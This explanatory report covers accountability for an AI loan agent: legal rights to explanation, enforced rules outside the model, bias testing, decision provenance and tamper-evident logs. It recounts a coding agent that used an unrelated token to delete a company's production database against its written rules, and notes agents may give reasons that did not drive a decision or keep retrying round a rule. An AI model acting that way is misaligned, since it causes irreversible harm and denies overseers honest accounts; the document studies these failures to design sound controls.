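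In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what applicants can ask for. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a legal commentary from CDBF, gives the contract's price as €10 a month. The Court ruled that the customer is entitled to an explanation that enables him to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). He must be able to see which of his personal data the company used, and how.

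The company doesn't have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula wouldn't be enough of an explanation because most people couldn't follow it. It could instead tell him how different data would have changed the result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the protection of those secrets against his right to an explanation.

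An explanation of an agent's decision must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". This standard is hard to meet when the agent is built on a language model, which may have no scoring formula to summarise. A bank could rerun an application with a missed payment removed and report whether the outcome changed. It could also ask the agent for its reasons, but a fluent answer may not describe what produced the decision.

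The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also lets consumers ask lenders for an explanation and a human review when automated processing forms part of a credit assessment. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses a loan to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she missed its internal standards or scored too low, and the duty applies even when its model is hard to explain. However, a lender could comply without mentioning that an AI agent made the decision. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched guidance specifically for agents in January 2026. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access in advance and to decide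 where a person must approve its actions. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

### Instructions, permissions and external rules

These laws bind companies, and the bank has to turn their requirements into limits that apply while the agent runs. It can instruct the model, withhold a permission from the agent, or have separate software check each action against a rule.

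| Limit | Example | If the model tries to cross it | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt tells the agent never to approve more than €10,000 | The approval goes through | The model misreads the instruction or disregards it |
| Missing permission | The agent has no tool for paying out money | The agent can't do it | The agent finds another way in, such as a stored password |
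| External rule | Software checks the amount before passing on an approval | The software blocks the approval or sends it to a clerk | The rule has a gap or relies on wrong data |

Instructions are still useful for requirements that are hard to put into code, such as taking account of an applicant's unusual circumstances. But a limit that exists only as an instruction depends on the model following it every time.

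On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses (Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*). The company's founder, Crane, published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about 30 hours later. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem, which it decided to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It looked for a token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. The deletion took one command and nine seconds, and the backups were lost with the database.

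PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. One prohibited destructive or irreversible "git" commands, which manage versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Read literally, the rule didn't cover deleting a volume at Railway, though most people would see that it applied in spirit. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The agent wrote it afterwards in answer to his question, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted. Crane's practical conclusion that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" doesn't depend on the confession.

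The permissions failed as well. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he didn't know that it also let the agent delete volumes. He blames Railway for giving every token full powers. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab disputes this and describes narrower tokens that Crane could have used, but accepts that the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious.

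Railway had an enforced limit that could have helped, but it applied only to volumes deleted on its website. Customers had 48 hours to reverse those deletions, while deletions through the API, the interface for other software, took effect immediately. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and an employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's forum.

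The damage was smaller than Crane feared. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. According to Abdelwahab, Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay applies no matter who sends the command or why. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes a customer who kept repeating deletions in August, thinking they had failed because the volumes were still listed. The data still remained recoverable for the full 48 hours.

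The bank should therefore check what the agent can reach as well as its official tools. Someone could log in with the agent's account, look for stored passwords and try actions the agent is forbidden to take. If the agent can write directly to the loan database, it can bypass even a careful rule on the official loan tool.

### Three rules for the loan agent

With external rules in place, the model can't act on the bank's systems directly. It writes out a proposed action, such as approving a particular application for €9,000, and the harness passes this to a separate program. The program checks the action against the rules, using facts from the bank's own records, then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a clerk. It records the result and, if it blocked the action, sends the reason back to the model. If no rule covers an action, the program blocks it.

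The bank might start with these rules:

1. Allow the agent to fetch a credit file only if the file belongs to the applicant whose case is open. Block any other request.
2. Allow an approval if the loan is €10,000 or less and the applicant's debt repayments, including the new loan, would take up no more than 35% of verified income. Escalate any other approval.
3. Block a refusal that cites a debt if the date of birth on the debt record differs from the applicant's. Escalate any other refusal.

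The first rule protects other customers' data. The second puts part of the bank's lending policy into code. The third deals with the kind of mistaken identity that led to a wrongful refusal in an earlier example. It also leaves every final refusal to a clerk, which helps the bank comply with Article 22 if the clerk really considers the case.

Suppose a self-employed plumber applies for a €9,000 loan. The agent requests his credit file, and the program allows the request because the applicant number matches the open case. The file lists an unpaid €6,000 debt that belongs to his father, who has the same name and once lived at the same address. The agent proposes a refusal, citing the debt. The program compares the dates of birth and blocks the refusal because the debt record gives 1961 and the application gives 1988.

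The agent sets the debt aside and tries again. The new loan would cost the plumber €220 a month, and he already pays €500 on other debts. He wrote on the form that he earns €2,400 a month, so the agent divides €720 by €2,400, gets 30%, and proposes an approval. But the program uses the income the bank verified from his account statements, only €1,900. This gives 38%, which is above the limit, so the program escalates the case. A clerk sees that the statements cover only the winter, when he has less work, and asks for the rest of the year before deciding.

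The program caught the wrong income because it didn't take the figure from the agent. If it had only checked the agent's 30% against the limit, it would have missed the mistake. The bank also shouldn't use a second AI model for checks that ordinary code can do. Code gives the same answer each time for the same data, so the bank can test it on loans of exactly €10,000 and €10,001 instead of estimating from hundreds of trials how often the check will fail.

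Even so, Rule 3 checks only the reasons the agent cites, which may not be the ones that influenced it. After the first block, the agent could have refused the plumber again, citing his low income while still giving weight to his father's debt. The program would have sent that refusal to a clerk, who would have had little reason to doubt it without knowing about the earlier attempt. The clerk's screen should therefore show any earlier blocks. The program should also stop the agent after two or three blocks, because an agent that keeps trying may find a way around the rule.

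Escalation also takes up clerks' time. If the agent proposed to refuse a third of the bank's 50,000 yearly applications, the clerks would have to review about 67 refusals every working day, plus the escalated approvals. The bank could escalate fewer cases, but then more people would be refused a loan without anyone looking at their application.

The same method works for some ethical limits that go beyond the law. The bank might decide that the agent must never offer a larger loan than the applicant requested, which the program can check by comparing two numbers. A rule against taking advantage of people in financial trouble is much harder to write, because nothing in the loan system records who is in trouble. The bank could escalate applications that show some warning signs, such as a third application in six months. It would also need someone to read a sample of the agent's conversations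 with applicants.

### Limits that only show across many decisions

The program can't detect discrimination by the agent from a single decision, so the bank has to compare results across groups after the agent has made many.

Suppose it compares the next 1,000 applications from men with the next 1,000 from women:

| Verified monthly income | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|
| €2,500 or more | 560 of 700 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
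| Less than €2,500 | 150 of 300 (50%) | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| All applicants | 710 of 1,000 (71%) | 620 of 1,000 (62%) |

Overall, the approval rate for women is nine percentage points lower. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.71 × 0.29 / 1,000 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000) ≈ 0.021

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 13 points. With only 100 applicants in each group, the same gap would have an interval from about −4 to 22 points, and the bank couldn't rule out chance. This is a serious difficulty for smaller groups, for which the bank may need years of applications.

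Men and women have the same approval rate within each income band, and the overall gap arises because more of the women are in the lower band. So the table gives no sign that the agent treats a woman differently from a man in the same band, but it doesn't rule this out. With these numbers, a true gap of about five points in the higher band or seven in the lower one could still produce equal observed rates.

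The table also doesn't show that the income criterion is fair. EU equality law also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral criterion puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without an objective justification. Income matters to whether someone can repay a loan. But if the bank's method of verifying income leaves out child benefit or irregular part-time earnings, more women than men may be placed in the lower band although they could afford the repayments. The bank would have to examine that method, because comparing approval rates within the bands can't reveal whether applicants were placed in the right band.

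Equal overall rates wouldn't prove that the agent is unbiased either. It might wrongly refuse some women and wrongly approve as many others, which would leave the overall rate unchanged. The rates also leave out people whom the bank's website discouraged from applying. Because clerks review the escalated cases, the final rates reflect their decisions as well as the agent's. The bank should make the same comparison for the agent's original proposals, in case the clerks are correcting a bias or adding one.

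The bank can also repeat the paired test from before deployment, this time changing only the applicant's sex. This test is better than the comparison of approval rates at finding direct use of sex. If the answers change consistently, the agent is probably using sex directly. If they don't, the agent may still be relying on something closely connected with sex, such as a career break. The comparison of approval rates is better at revealing a criterion like this that puts women at a disadvantage.

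Comparing ethnic groups or people with disabilities is harder, because the GDPR normally forbids the bank to process data about ethnic origin or health. Article 4a, which the 2026 regulation added to the AI Act, allows both buyers and vendors to use such data where strictly necessary to detect or correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas, the bank must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough, and must delete the data it used once it has corrected the bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that the amendment creates no duty to look for bias.

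If the bank finds a gap that it can't justify, it has to find the instruction, data or lending criterion that causes the gap, change it, and repeat the comparison on new applications. Adding another rule to the program won't fix the gap, since a rule that blocked men's approvals until the rates matched would itself treat applicants differently because of their sex. While the bank corrects the cause and checks the results, clerks can decide the affected cases themselves. The bank should also reopen the refusals it has already sent.

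## Decision provenance: recording how a decision came about

The bank has to find the refusals it should reopen. If the cause was faulty data, it needs a list of every decision that used that data, which is hard to get from case files organised by applicant.

In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed recording which data, components, rules and people led to a decision, and what followed from it. The idea extends provenance in computing, which is the history of where a piece of data came from, what people and programs did to it, and where it went. The researchers compare decision provenance to tracking goods through a supply chain. A carmaker that finds a faulty brake wants to know which factory made it and which other cars have brakes from the same batch.

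Decision provenance records events and the connections between them, for example that a particular refusal used a particular copy of a credit file. A log only lists events in the order they happened, such as "09:14, fetched credit file". A trace covers a single run of the agent, while provenance extends back to whoever supplied the file and forward to the letter the applicant received.

An explanation is different again, because it is what somebody tells a person about the decision. The bank can use provenance to check the facts in an explanation, but provenance can't show how the model weighed those facts. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a similar limit for records of an agent's origins, which can prove where the agent came from and how its makers built it, but not why it acts as it does.

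### The W3C model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for such records, *PROV-DM* (2013). The model has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for what happened. Agents in this sense include people and organisations, so the clerk and the bank are agents, along with the AI.

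Standard relations join the three types:

| Relation | Example from the bank |
|---|---|
| used | A model call used a copy of the credit file |
| was generated by | The proposed refusal was generated by the model call |
| was derived from | A summary of debts was derived from the credit file |
| was associated with | The review was associated with a clerk |
| was attributed to | The final decision was attributed to the clerk |
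| acted on behalf of | The clerk acted on behalf of the bank |

Because entities must have fixed aspects, a thing that changes can be more than one entity. In W3C's example of a car driven from Boston to Cambridge, the car in each city can be a separate entity. In the same way, an applicant's credit file on 31 March is a different entity from her file on 10 April. If the bank records only that the agent used "her credit file", it can't later tell whether the agent used an old version.

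W3C also warns that the result of an activity doesn't necessarily derive from everything used in it. A painter may mix some paint while working on a painting but never apply it to the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Likewise, an agent may read a document that makes no difference to its decision.

### Extending the model to AI agents

The W3C model has no specific terms for prompts or language models. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. In this version, an AI agent runs tools, and a tool run can use one or more calls to a model. Each call uses a prompt and a particular model, with its provider and settings, and generates a response. All of these are recorded in the same graph as the data and programs around the agent, so an investigator can trace a mistake between the agent and its surroundings.

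The group's open-source software, Flowcept, captures the records while the agent works. A programmer adds one line of code above each tool and wraps the connection to the model. Flowcept then saves the inputs, outputs, prompts and responses, and the relations between them.

The researchers demonstrated this on a workflow for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The printer builds a part in layers. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model simulates options for the next layers, a program scores the options, and an agent using GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision could affect thousands of later layers.

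With the records in one graph, a user could ask:

- What data lay behind a decision, all the way back to the original input?
- Which options and scores did the agent have for layer 2, and what reasoning did it give?
- What were the exact prompt and response behind a surprising choice?
- How did a decision influence later ones?
- Where did an error start, and what did it affect?

A bank would want to ask nearly all of these questions about a loan, but the demonstration was preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still being developed, so the researchers used a workflow that imitated it. They showed how to answer the questions but didn't report how much recording slowed the agent or whether it helped people find errors faster. The software also recorded only an ID and a name for the agent itself, so a bank would have to add the agent's version.

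### A refusal and the file behind it

Suppose a nurse applies for a €6,000 loan on 14 May, and the bank refuses her because of an unpaid €3,000 debt to a furniture shop. A week later she complains, saying she paid off the debt on 2 April. The credit agency confirms this and says it updated her file on 10 April.

To investigate, the bank needs a record with at least these parts:

| What to record | In the nurse's case |
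|---|---|
| Model | The exact version and its settings |
| Instructions | Version 31 of the vendor's prompt and version 8 of the bank's |
| Retrieved documents | Version 12 of the lending policy, with the passage on unpaid debts |
| Tool results | A copy of her credit file, with its identifier, source and date |
| Rule checks | The dates of birth matched, and the program escalated the refusal |
| Human actions | A named clerk saw the proposal and the debt, and confirmed the refusal |
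| Authority | The internal rule that lets this clerk refuse loans of up to €10,000 |

If the vendor won't disclose its prompt, the bank can record the version number and require the vendor to keep the text. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review of how scientists use AI in computing, recommends also recording any confidence estimate and the rule that turned the model's output into an action. It notes that PROV-AGENT is mainly for models that work from prompts. If the bank also scores applicants with a conventional statistical model, there will be no prompt to save, but the bank still needs to record the model's version, its inputs and the cut-off score.

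The graph for the nurse's refusal looks like this in words:

1. An import on 31 March generated a copy of her credit file from the agency's data.
2. The agent's fetch on 14 May used that copy and generated a tool result.
3. A model call used the prompt, the tool result and the lending policy, and generated a proposal to refuse.
4. A rule check used the proposal and the two dates of birth, and generated an escalation.
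5. The clerk's review used the escalation and the proposal, and generated the refusal.

The investigator starts from the refusal and works backwards. No step after the import looks wrong. The clerk saw a debt that was in the file, the rule check compared the right dates, and the agent applied the policy correctly. The investigator finds the problem only on reaching the copy of the file, which was six weeks old when the agent used it. The bank imports updated files every night, but for one group of customers the imports had failed since 1 April, and the tool had kept returning the old copies.

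The graph shows that the agent read the old credit file but not that the file caused the refusal, so W3C's warning about unused paint applies here. The bank can test for this by running the case again with only the credit file changed. If the agent proposes a refusal in 19 of 20 runs with the old copy and in none of 20 with the current one, the old file almost certainly caused the refusal. This test requires the same version of the model, which may no longer be available if the complaint comes a year later.

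The bank then searches forwards from the old copy and finds two more decisions that used it. On 20 April an automatic review cut the nurse's overdraft limit. On 2 May a clerk refused a car loan that she and her husband had applied for together. The loan agent took no part in either decision, so a search of its traces would have missed both.

A wider search, starting from the failed imports, finds 212 loan applications, including the nurse's, for which the agent or a clerk used an outdated file. In 180 of them, the old and current files match on everything relevant to the lending policy. That leaves 19 refusals and 13 approvals to reopen. The approvals are included because an old file may leave out a new debt.

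Singh and colleagues also suggest using provenance to prevent errors, for instance by screening out data past its expiry date. The bank could add a rule that blocks any decision based on a credit file more than seven days old.

### Why a chronological log is not enough

Suppose the agent had fetched the nurse's file twice, getting the old copy first and a current one a few seconds later. The log would list two fetches, a policy search and a proposed refusal. The agent could have based the proposal on either copy, though a reader would naturally assume it used the current one.

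The order of an agent's steps is generally a poor guide to which steps depend on which, because the agent may reuse a result from many steps earlier and two neighbouring steps may be unrelated. *AGENTTRAILS* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that tries to reconstruct the missing dependencies from an ordinary log after the run has finished.

AgentTrails builds a graph that treats each tool call as an activity and its inputs and outputs as entities. It first looks for exact matches. If one call produced a file and a later call named that file's identifier, the software connects the two. Next it looks for weaker evidence, such as a number or search term that appears in an earlier result and in a later call, and saves these matches as candidates. A language model then proposes corrections to the graph, and the software accepts only those that refer to real items and fit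 the order of events. The user can see which connections came from exact matches, which are only candidates, and which the model edited.

In the nurse's case, a refusal that included the old copy's identifier would give an exact match. If it included only "€3,000", it would give a candidate match, because the same figure might appear on her application form as her monthly income.

Wu and colleagues demonstrate the prototype on a physics calculation and on analyses of genetic data, but they haven't yet established how often its connections are right. They marked the 234 correct connections in ten traces by hand. They call the preliminary results promising but give no figures, and a full evaluation is still under way. They also haven't tested very long traces or large collections, which a bank with 50,000 applications a year would have.

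Reconstruction also can't recover what nobody logged. If the tool didn't record the date of the credit file, AgentTrails can't supply it. A bank still negotiating with a vendor should therefore ask for software that records the connections as the agent works, and use reconstruction mainly for older logs.

### Dividing responsibility between two agents

Provenance can show that products from several companies contributed to a decision, but not how to divide the blame. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to calculate it. They begin with each party's causal contribution to a harm:

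κ(*p*) = Pr(ω | τ) − Pr(ω | τ₋ₚ)

Here ω is the harm, τ is the run as it happened, and τ₋ₚ is the same run with the relevant decisions of party *p* removed or made harmless. The contribution κ is the amount by which the party raised the chance of harm. A party's share of responsibility is proportional to κ if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero if it could not. The test is what a reasonably informed company in the party's position would have expected, so a vendor can't avoid responsibility by failing to test its product. Any remaining responsibility falls on institutions that could have closed the gap but didn't, for example through standards or monitoring.

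Suppose the loan agent delegates the credit check to a data agent from another vendor. The data agent reads the outdated file and replies that the nurse has one unpaid debt, without mentioning the file's date. The loan agent doesn't ask for the date and proposes a refusal. When the bank replays the case many times, it gets a wrongful refusal in 95% of runs. This falls to 5% if the data agent reads a current file, and to 35% if the loan agent asks how old the file is. The contributions are:

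- data agent's vendor: 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90
- loan agent's vendor: 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60

If both vendors could have foreseen the problem, their shares are in the ratio three to two. The formula doesn't determine how large those shares are, because Hu and colleagues define the institutional share as whatever remains, and none of their conditions determines its size. The vendors' shares could be 60% and 40%, or 30% and 20% with the other half going to institutions.

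The decision about what was foreseeable can also matter more than the arithmetic. If the data agent's vendor had promised that its files were never more than a day old, a court might find that the loan agent's vendor had no reason to ask about their age. The loan agent's vendor would then bear no share, although its contribution would still be 0.60. Hu and colleagues accept that such questions need human judgement.

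The method gives a worse answer when either mistake would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose both agents had read the outdated file separately, and either report alone would have led to the refusal. Correcting one agent would leave the chance of a wrongful refusal at 95%, so both contributions would be zero and neither vendor would bear responsibility. Philosophers call this overdetermination, a familiar problem for any account based on what would have happened without a given cause.

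The paper's experiments don't test the shares. Hu and colleagues trained monitors to predict from an agent's steps so far whether it was about to fail. The monitors did much better than chance on four sets of benchmark tasks. They could help a bank stop a bad run early, but they can predict a failure without identifying who caused it.

The proposal is still a useful guide to what evidence to keep. The bank should save the exact messages between the two agents, and what each vendor had disclosed about its product and when. It can record the delegation with W3C's "acted on behalf of" relation, under which the delegating party keeps some responsibility for the result. The bank still has to answer to the nurse, whatever the vendors owe each other.

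### How much to record, and with what

FINOS is a foundation through which financial firms work together on open-source software. Its *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability* gives banks a scale for deciding how much detail to keep about an agent's decisions.

| Tier | What the organisation records | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic security events, and a document justifying the choice to keep so little | Low-stakes work under human oversight, where a data leak is the bigger risk |
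| 1 | Data sources, times, prompts, tool calls and outcomes | Testing, and decisions with moderate stakes |
| 2 | Tier 1, plus reasons that the agent writes before it calls a tool | Customer-facing decisions and regulated activities |
| 3 | Tier 2, plus full context, tamper-evident storage and live monitoring | High-risk financial transactions and fully autonomous systems |

A loan agent needs at least Tier 2 by these criteria, and Tier 3 if it decides alone. In FINOS's own reading, Tier 3 satisfies the basic logging requirement in Article 12 of the AI Act, while Tiers 0 and 1 fall short for high-risk systems. Article 12 doesn't specifically require written reasons. FINOS notes that some model providers hide part of their models' reasoning, so a bank using those models can't fully reach Tier 3.

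A higher tier isn't always more informative about a given error. Tier 2 mainly adds the agent's stated reasons, which may not reflect what produced the decision. In the nurse's case, the agent would have written, accurately, that her file contained an unpaid debt. The date of the file exposed the mistake, and a bank could record that date at Tier 1. An organisation with a limited budget should probably prioritise exact versions and dates over longer written reasons.

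Much of the software for capturing traces uses names from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. The basic unit of a trace is the span, a record of one operation with a start and an end. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets names for operations such as calling a model, retrieving a document and running a tool, and has fields for the model, the agent's version and the data source. Shared names make it easier for a bank to move its traces between products. Honeycomb, one such product, uses the names to display an agent's steps on a timeline.

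These conventions make the system instructions and the messages sent to the model "opt-in", so a product can follow them and still not save the prompt. The bank should require the vendor to turn these fields on. A data source identifier may show only that the agent consulted the credit database, not which copy of a file it read. The bank would probably have to add an identifier for each copy and record its own rule checks and the clerks' actions. It could then write the connections between these records in W3C's format with a Python library such as prov.

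The conventions are also still changing. Retrieval got its own kind of span only in version 1.40, according to a history by the database company Greptime (2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. The contract's clauses on record format and notice of changes should therefore cover the version of the conventions too.

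### Cost, privacy and volume

FINOS warns that the higher tiers significantly increase costs, because the agent has to generate more text and the bank has to store it. Hu and colleagues argue that provenance will pay for itself by making organisations willing to delegate, because a lack of trust holds agents back more than a lack of capability. They may be right, but their main evidence is an analogy with self-driving cars.

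Storing the essential records is cheap. If the text of each run took up 200 kilobytes, a year's 50,000 applications would need 10 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Paying staff to connect the agent, the rule program and the clerks' software would cost much more. But without those connections, the bank in the example would have had to recheck all of the roughly 7,000 applications it received between the failed import and the complaint, instead of 212.

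Privacy is a harder problem. A full record of a loan decision contains much of the applicant's financial history, and each extra copy increases the risk of theft or misuse. The bank can reduce this risk by keeping each credit file once, in a restricted store, and putting only its identifier, source and date in the graph. An engineer could then trace the failed imports without seeing anyone's debts. The identifiers are still personal data if the bank can link them to applicants, so the graph also needs access controls and a retention period.

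Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, suggest redacting sensitive content, limiting how long organisations keep it, or keeping only a summary of the provenance. Each of these limits what later investigations can do. After the bank deletes the nurse's old credit file, for example, it can still find the decisions that used the file, though it can't rerun them. But provenance can also help the bank meet its data protection duties, because it shows where an applicant's data came from and who received it.

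The bank doesn't need anyone to read all 50,000 graphs a year, which nobody could do. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021) argue in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* that records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate, and comprehensible to the people who will use them. The nurse needs to know that the bank relied on a file from 31 March that listed a debt she had since paid. An auditor may need the whole graph, but only for a sample of cases.

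Investigators can search the records instead of reading through them. Flowcept lets people ask questions in ordinary language through a chat window, but an AI agent handles the questions, so people should check any important answer against the records. A search finds only what someone thought to look for, so the bank should run some searches automatically, such as a nightly check for data sources that have stopped updating. That check would have caught the failed imports in early April.

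## Showing that a record is complete and unaltered

All of these searches depend on records that somebody could have changed, and the party whose conduct is in question often keeps them. The bank's records showed that its failed imports had led to the nurse's refusal. If an employee had edited one line to show that the agent used the file of 10 April, which no longer listed the debt, the agent would have seemed to invent the debt. The blame would then have shifted from the bank to the vendor. A vendor that stores the traces on its own servers could also alter them to shift blame.

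Four properties matter to anyone who has to rely on such a record:

| Property | Meaning | How the nurse's record could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the record since it was made | An employee changes the date of the credit file |
| Authorship | The record comes from the person or system it names | Someone enters a review under the name of a clerk who never saw the case |
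| Completeness | Nothing relevant is missing | The log leaves out an earlier proposal that the rule program blocked |
| Truth | What the record says is correct | The credit file lists a debt that she has paid |

A vendor that advertises "tamper-proof logs" is usually offering a way to show that entries have not been altered, and perhaps who wrote them. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, advises buyers to ask such a vendor which record the agent does not write.

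### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length, from one word to a whole credit file, into a short code of fixed length called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even a comma gives a completely different hash. In practice, nobody can construct two files with the same hash. If the bank records the hash of a credit file on 14 May, anyone who has that hash can later check whether the file has changed by hashing it again and comparing the two.

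Anyone can compute a hash, so it doesn't show who made the record. The bank needs a digital signature for that. The signer keeps a private key secret and shares a public key. Software uses the private key to calculate a signature for one document, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the document. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this text. If the clerk's colleagues could use her key, it doesn't show that she was the one who signed. And if the agent's harness holds the key, it can also sign false entries.

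### A chain of five entries

If the bank hashed each entry separately, someone could delete an entry together with its hash and leave no sign. A hash chain prevents this by calculating each hash from the previous hash and the new record:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

*r*ₙ is the new record, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the record and the previous hash. The table shows a chain for the nurse's application, with invented hashes of only four characters. The last column shows the chain after someone has changed the date in entry 3 and recalculated everything after it.

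| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Application for €6,000 arrives | 4b7e | 4b7e |
| 2 | Agent reads lending policy, version 12 | 91c0 | 91c0 |
| 3 | Agent fetches credit file of 31 March (changed to 10 April) | e25a | 07fd |
| 4 | Agent proposes a refusal | 3d18 | b963 |
| 5 | Clerk confirms the refusal | a6f4 | 58ce |

If the employee changes only the date, an auditor who recalculates the chain gets 07fd for entry 3 but finds e25a in the log. If the employee also replaces that hash, the mismatch moves to entry 4, because the bank calculated that entry's hash, 3d18, from e25a. To remove the mismatch, the employee has to replace every hash from entry 3 to the end of the chain.

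A secret key can stop people who don't have it from altering a record and rebuilding the hash chain to hide the change. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of a chain whose hashes can't be calculated without such a key. The researchers edited, deleted, reordered and forged entries in short logs 500 times. The software detected all 500 changes, as expected from the mathematics, but the attacker in the test never had the key. A bank that runs the whole system does have it, so it could rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards and every check would pass.

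However, the rebuilt chain ends in 58ce instead of a6f4. If the bank had sent a6f4 to an outsider on the evening of 14 May, the nurse's lawyer could compare the two hashes and see that something had changed. The outsider could be a timestamping service, an auditor or a public log, and would learn nothing about the nurse because it would receive only a hash. It must be independent of the bank. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that an append-only log (one that accepts new entries but no changes) still requires trust in the operator if the operator runs it.

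An outside deposit protects only the entries made before it. If the bank deposits a hash every midnight, an employee has until midnight to rewrite that day's entries. More frequent deposits shorten this period but take more time. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) reports that hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, while a request to an outside timestamping service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds.

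An operator can also use a chain and still meet a duty to delete personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a chain that covers a hash of each entry's sensitive content, so the operator can erase the content and still verify the chain. But a hash can reveal a short value. Someone could find an applicant's income by hashing every plausible income and looking for a match, unless the bank adds a random value before hashing and later erases that value too.

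### Checking one entry among a million

If each of the bank's 50,000 yearly applications produces 20 entries, a year's log has a million entries. To check the nurse's entry against a deposited hash, an auditor may have to recalculate the hash chain through thousands of entries about other people. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs.

In a log with four entries, A to D, the software hashes each entry, then combines the hashes of A and B into one and those of C and D into another. It combines these two into a single hash, the root, which the bank deposits with an outsider. To prove later that C was in the log without showing the auditor the other entries, the bank supplies C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines that hash with the hash of D, combines the result with the hash for A and B, and checks whether the final hash matches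 the root.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree, and so one hash to the proof. The proof for one entry among a million (about 2²⁰) therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed a 3-kilobyte proof.

Certificate Transparency already uses Merkle trees for public logs of billions of certificates, which prove a website's identity to a browser. The logs can also prove that a newer version contains everything in an older one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, points out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* that anyone with a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the log contains that certificate. If the log can't supply the proof, the timestamp is evidence against the log.

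### Two drafts for agent records

Two documents submitted to the IETF in 2026 apply these techniques to AI agents. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which expire after six months unless someone renews them, and the IETF has adopted neither as a standard.

Sharif's Agent Audit Trail proposes a common format with 12 required fields, including the agent's version, the type of action, its outcome and the hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional. In high-risk systems, the logger must write an entry before the agent moves money or changes an outside system, and another afterwards. A log written only afterwards can't show that anyone checked the action first.

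In the draft's example, an agent pays someone £500, which produces six entries: the start of the session, a request for sanctions screening, the answer, the decision to approve, the payment, and the end of the session. The last entry gives the number of entries and a combined hash of the session, so that a check can detect if someone has cut off the end. A simple chain would still verify in that case.

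The entries contain hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs, never the data itself. The log could be used to confirm that the bank still has the credit file the agent used, but the bank would have to store the file separately. The draft's mapping to legal requirements is also unreliable. It gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duties, although the EU had already postponed them, and wrongly describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for life-cycle processes.

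*Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) proposes recording each authorisation instead of each action. Most logs record only actions that happen, so they omit those that a rule blocked. In the plumber's case, the program blocked a refusal based on his father's debt. A signed record of that block would prove that the agent had tried to refuse him for that reason, but the paper notes that few systems keep such records and almost none sign them. Unused permissions also leave evidence. If a clerk authorises a loan and the customer never gets the money, the authorisation remains on record without a matching payment.

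B also warns that two matching records don't show which event came first. A clerk might approve a loan an hour after the money went out, and the approval and payment would still agree on the name and amount. The bank can rule this out by having the approval generate an unpredictable code, which the payment system requires before it pays. The code must expire and work only once, or an old approval could cover later payments. A signed refusal is also weak evidence if the agent could have paid without asking permission.

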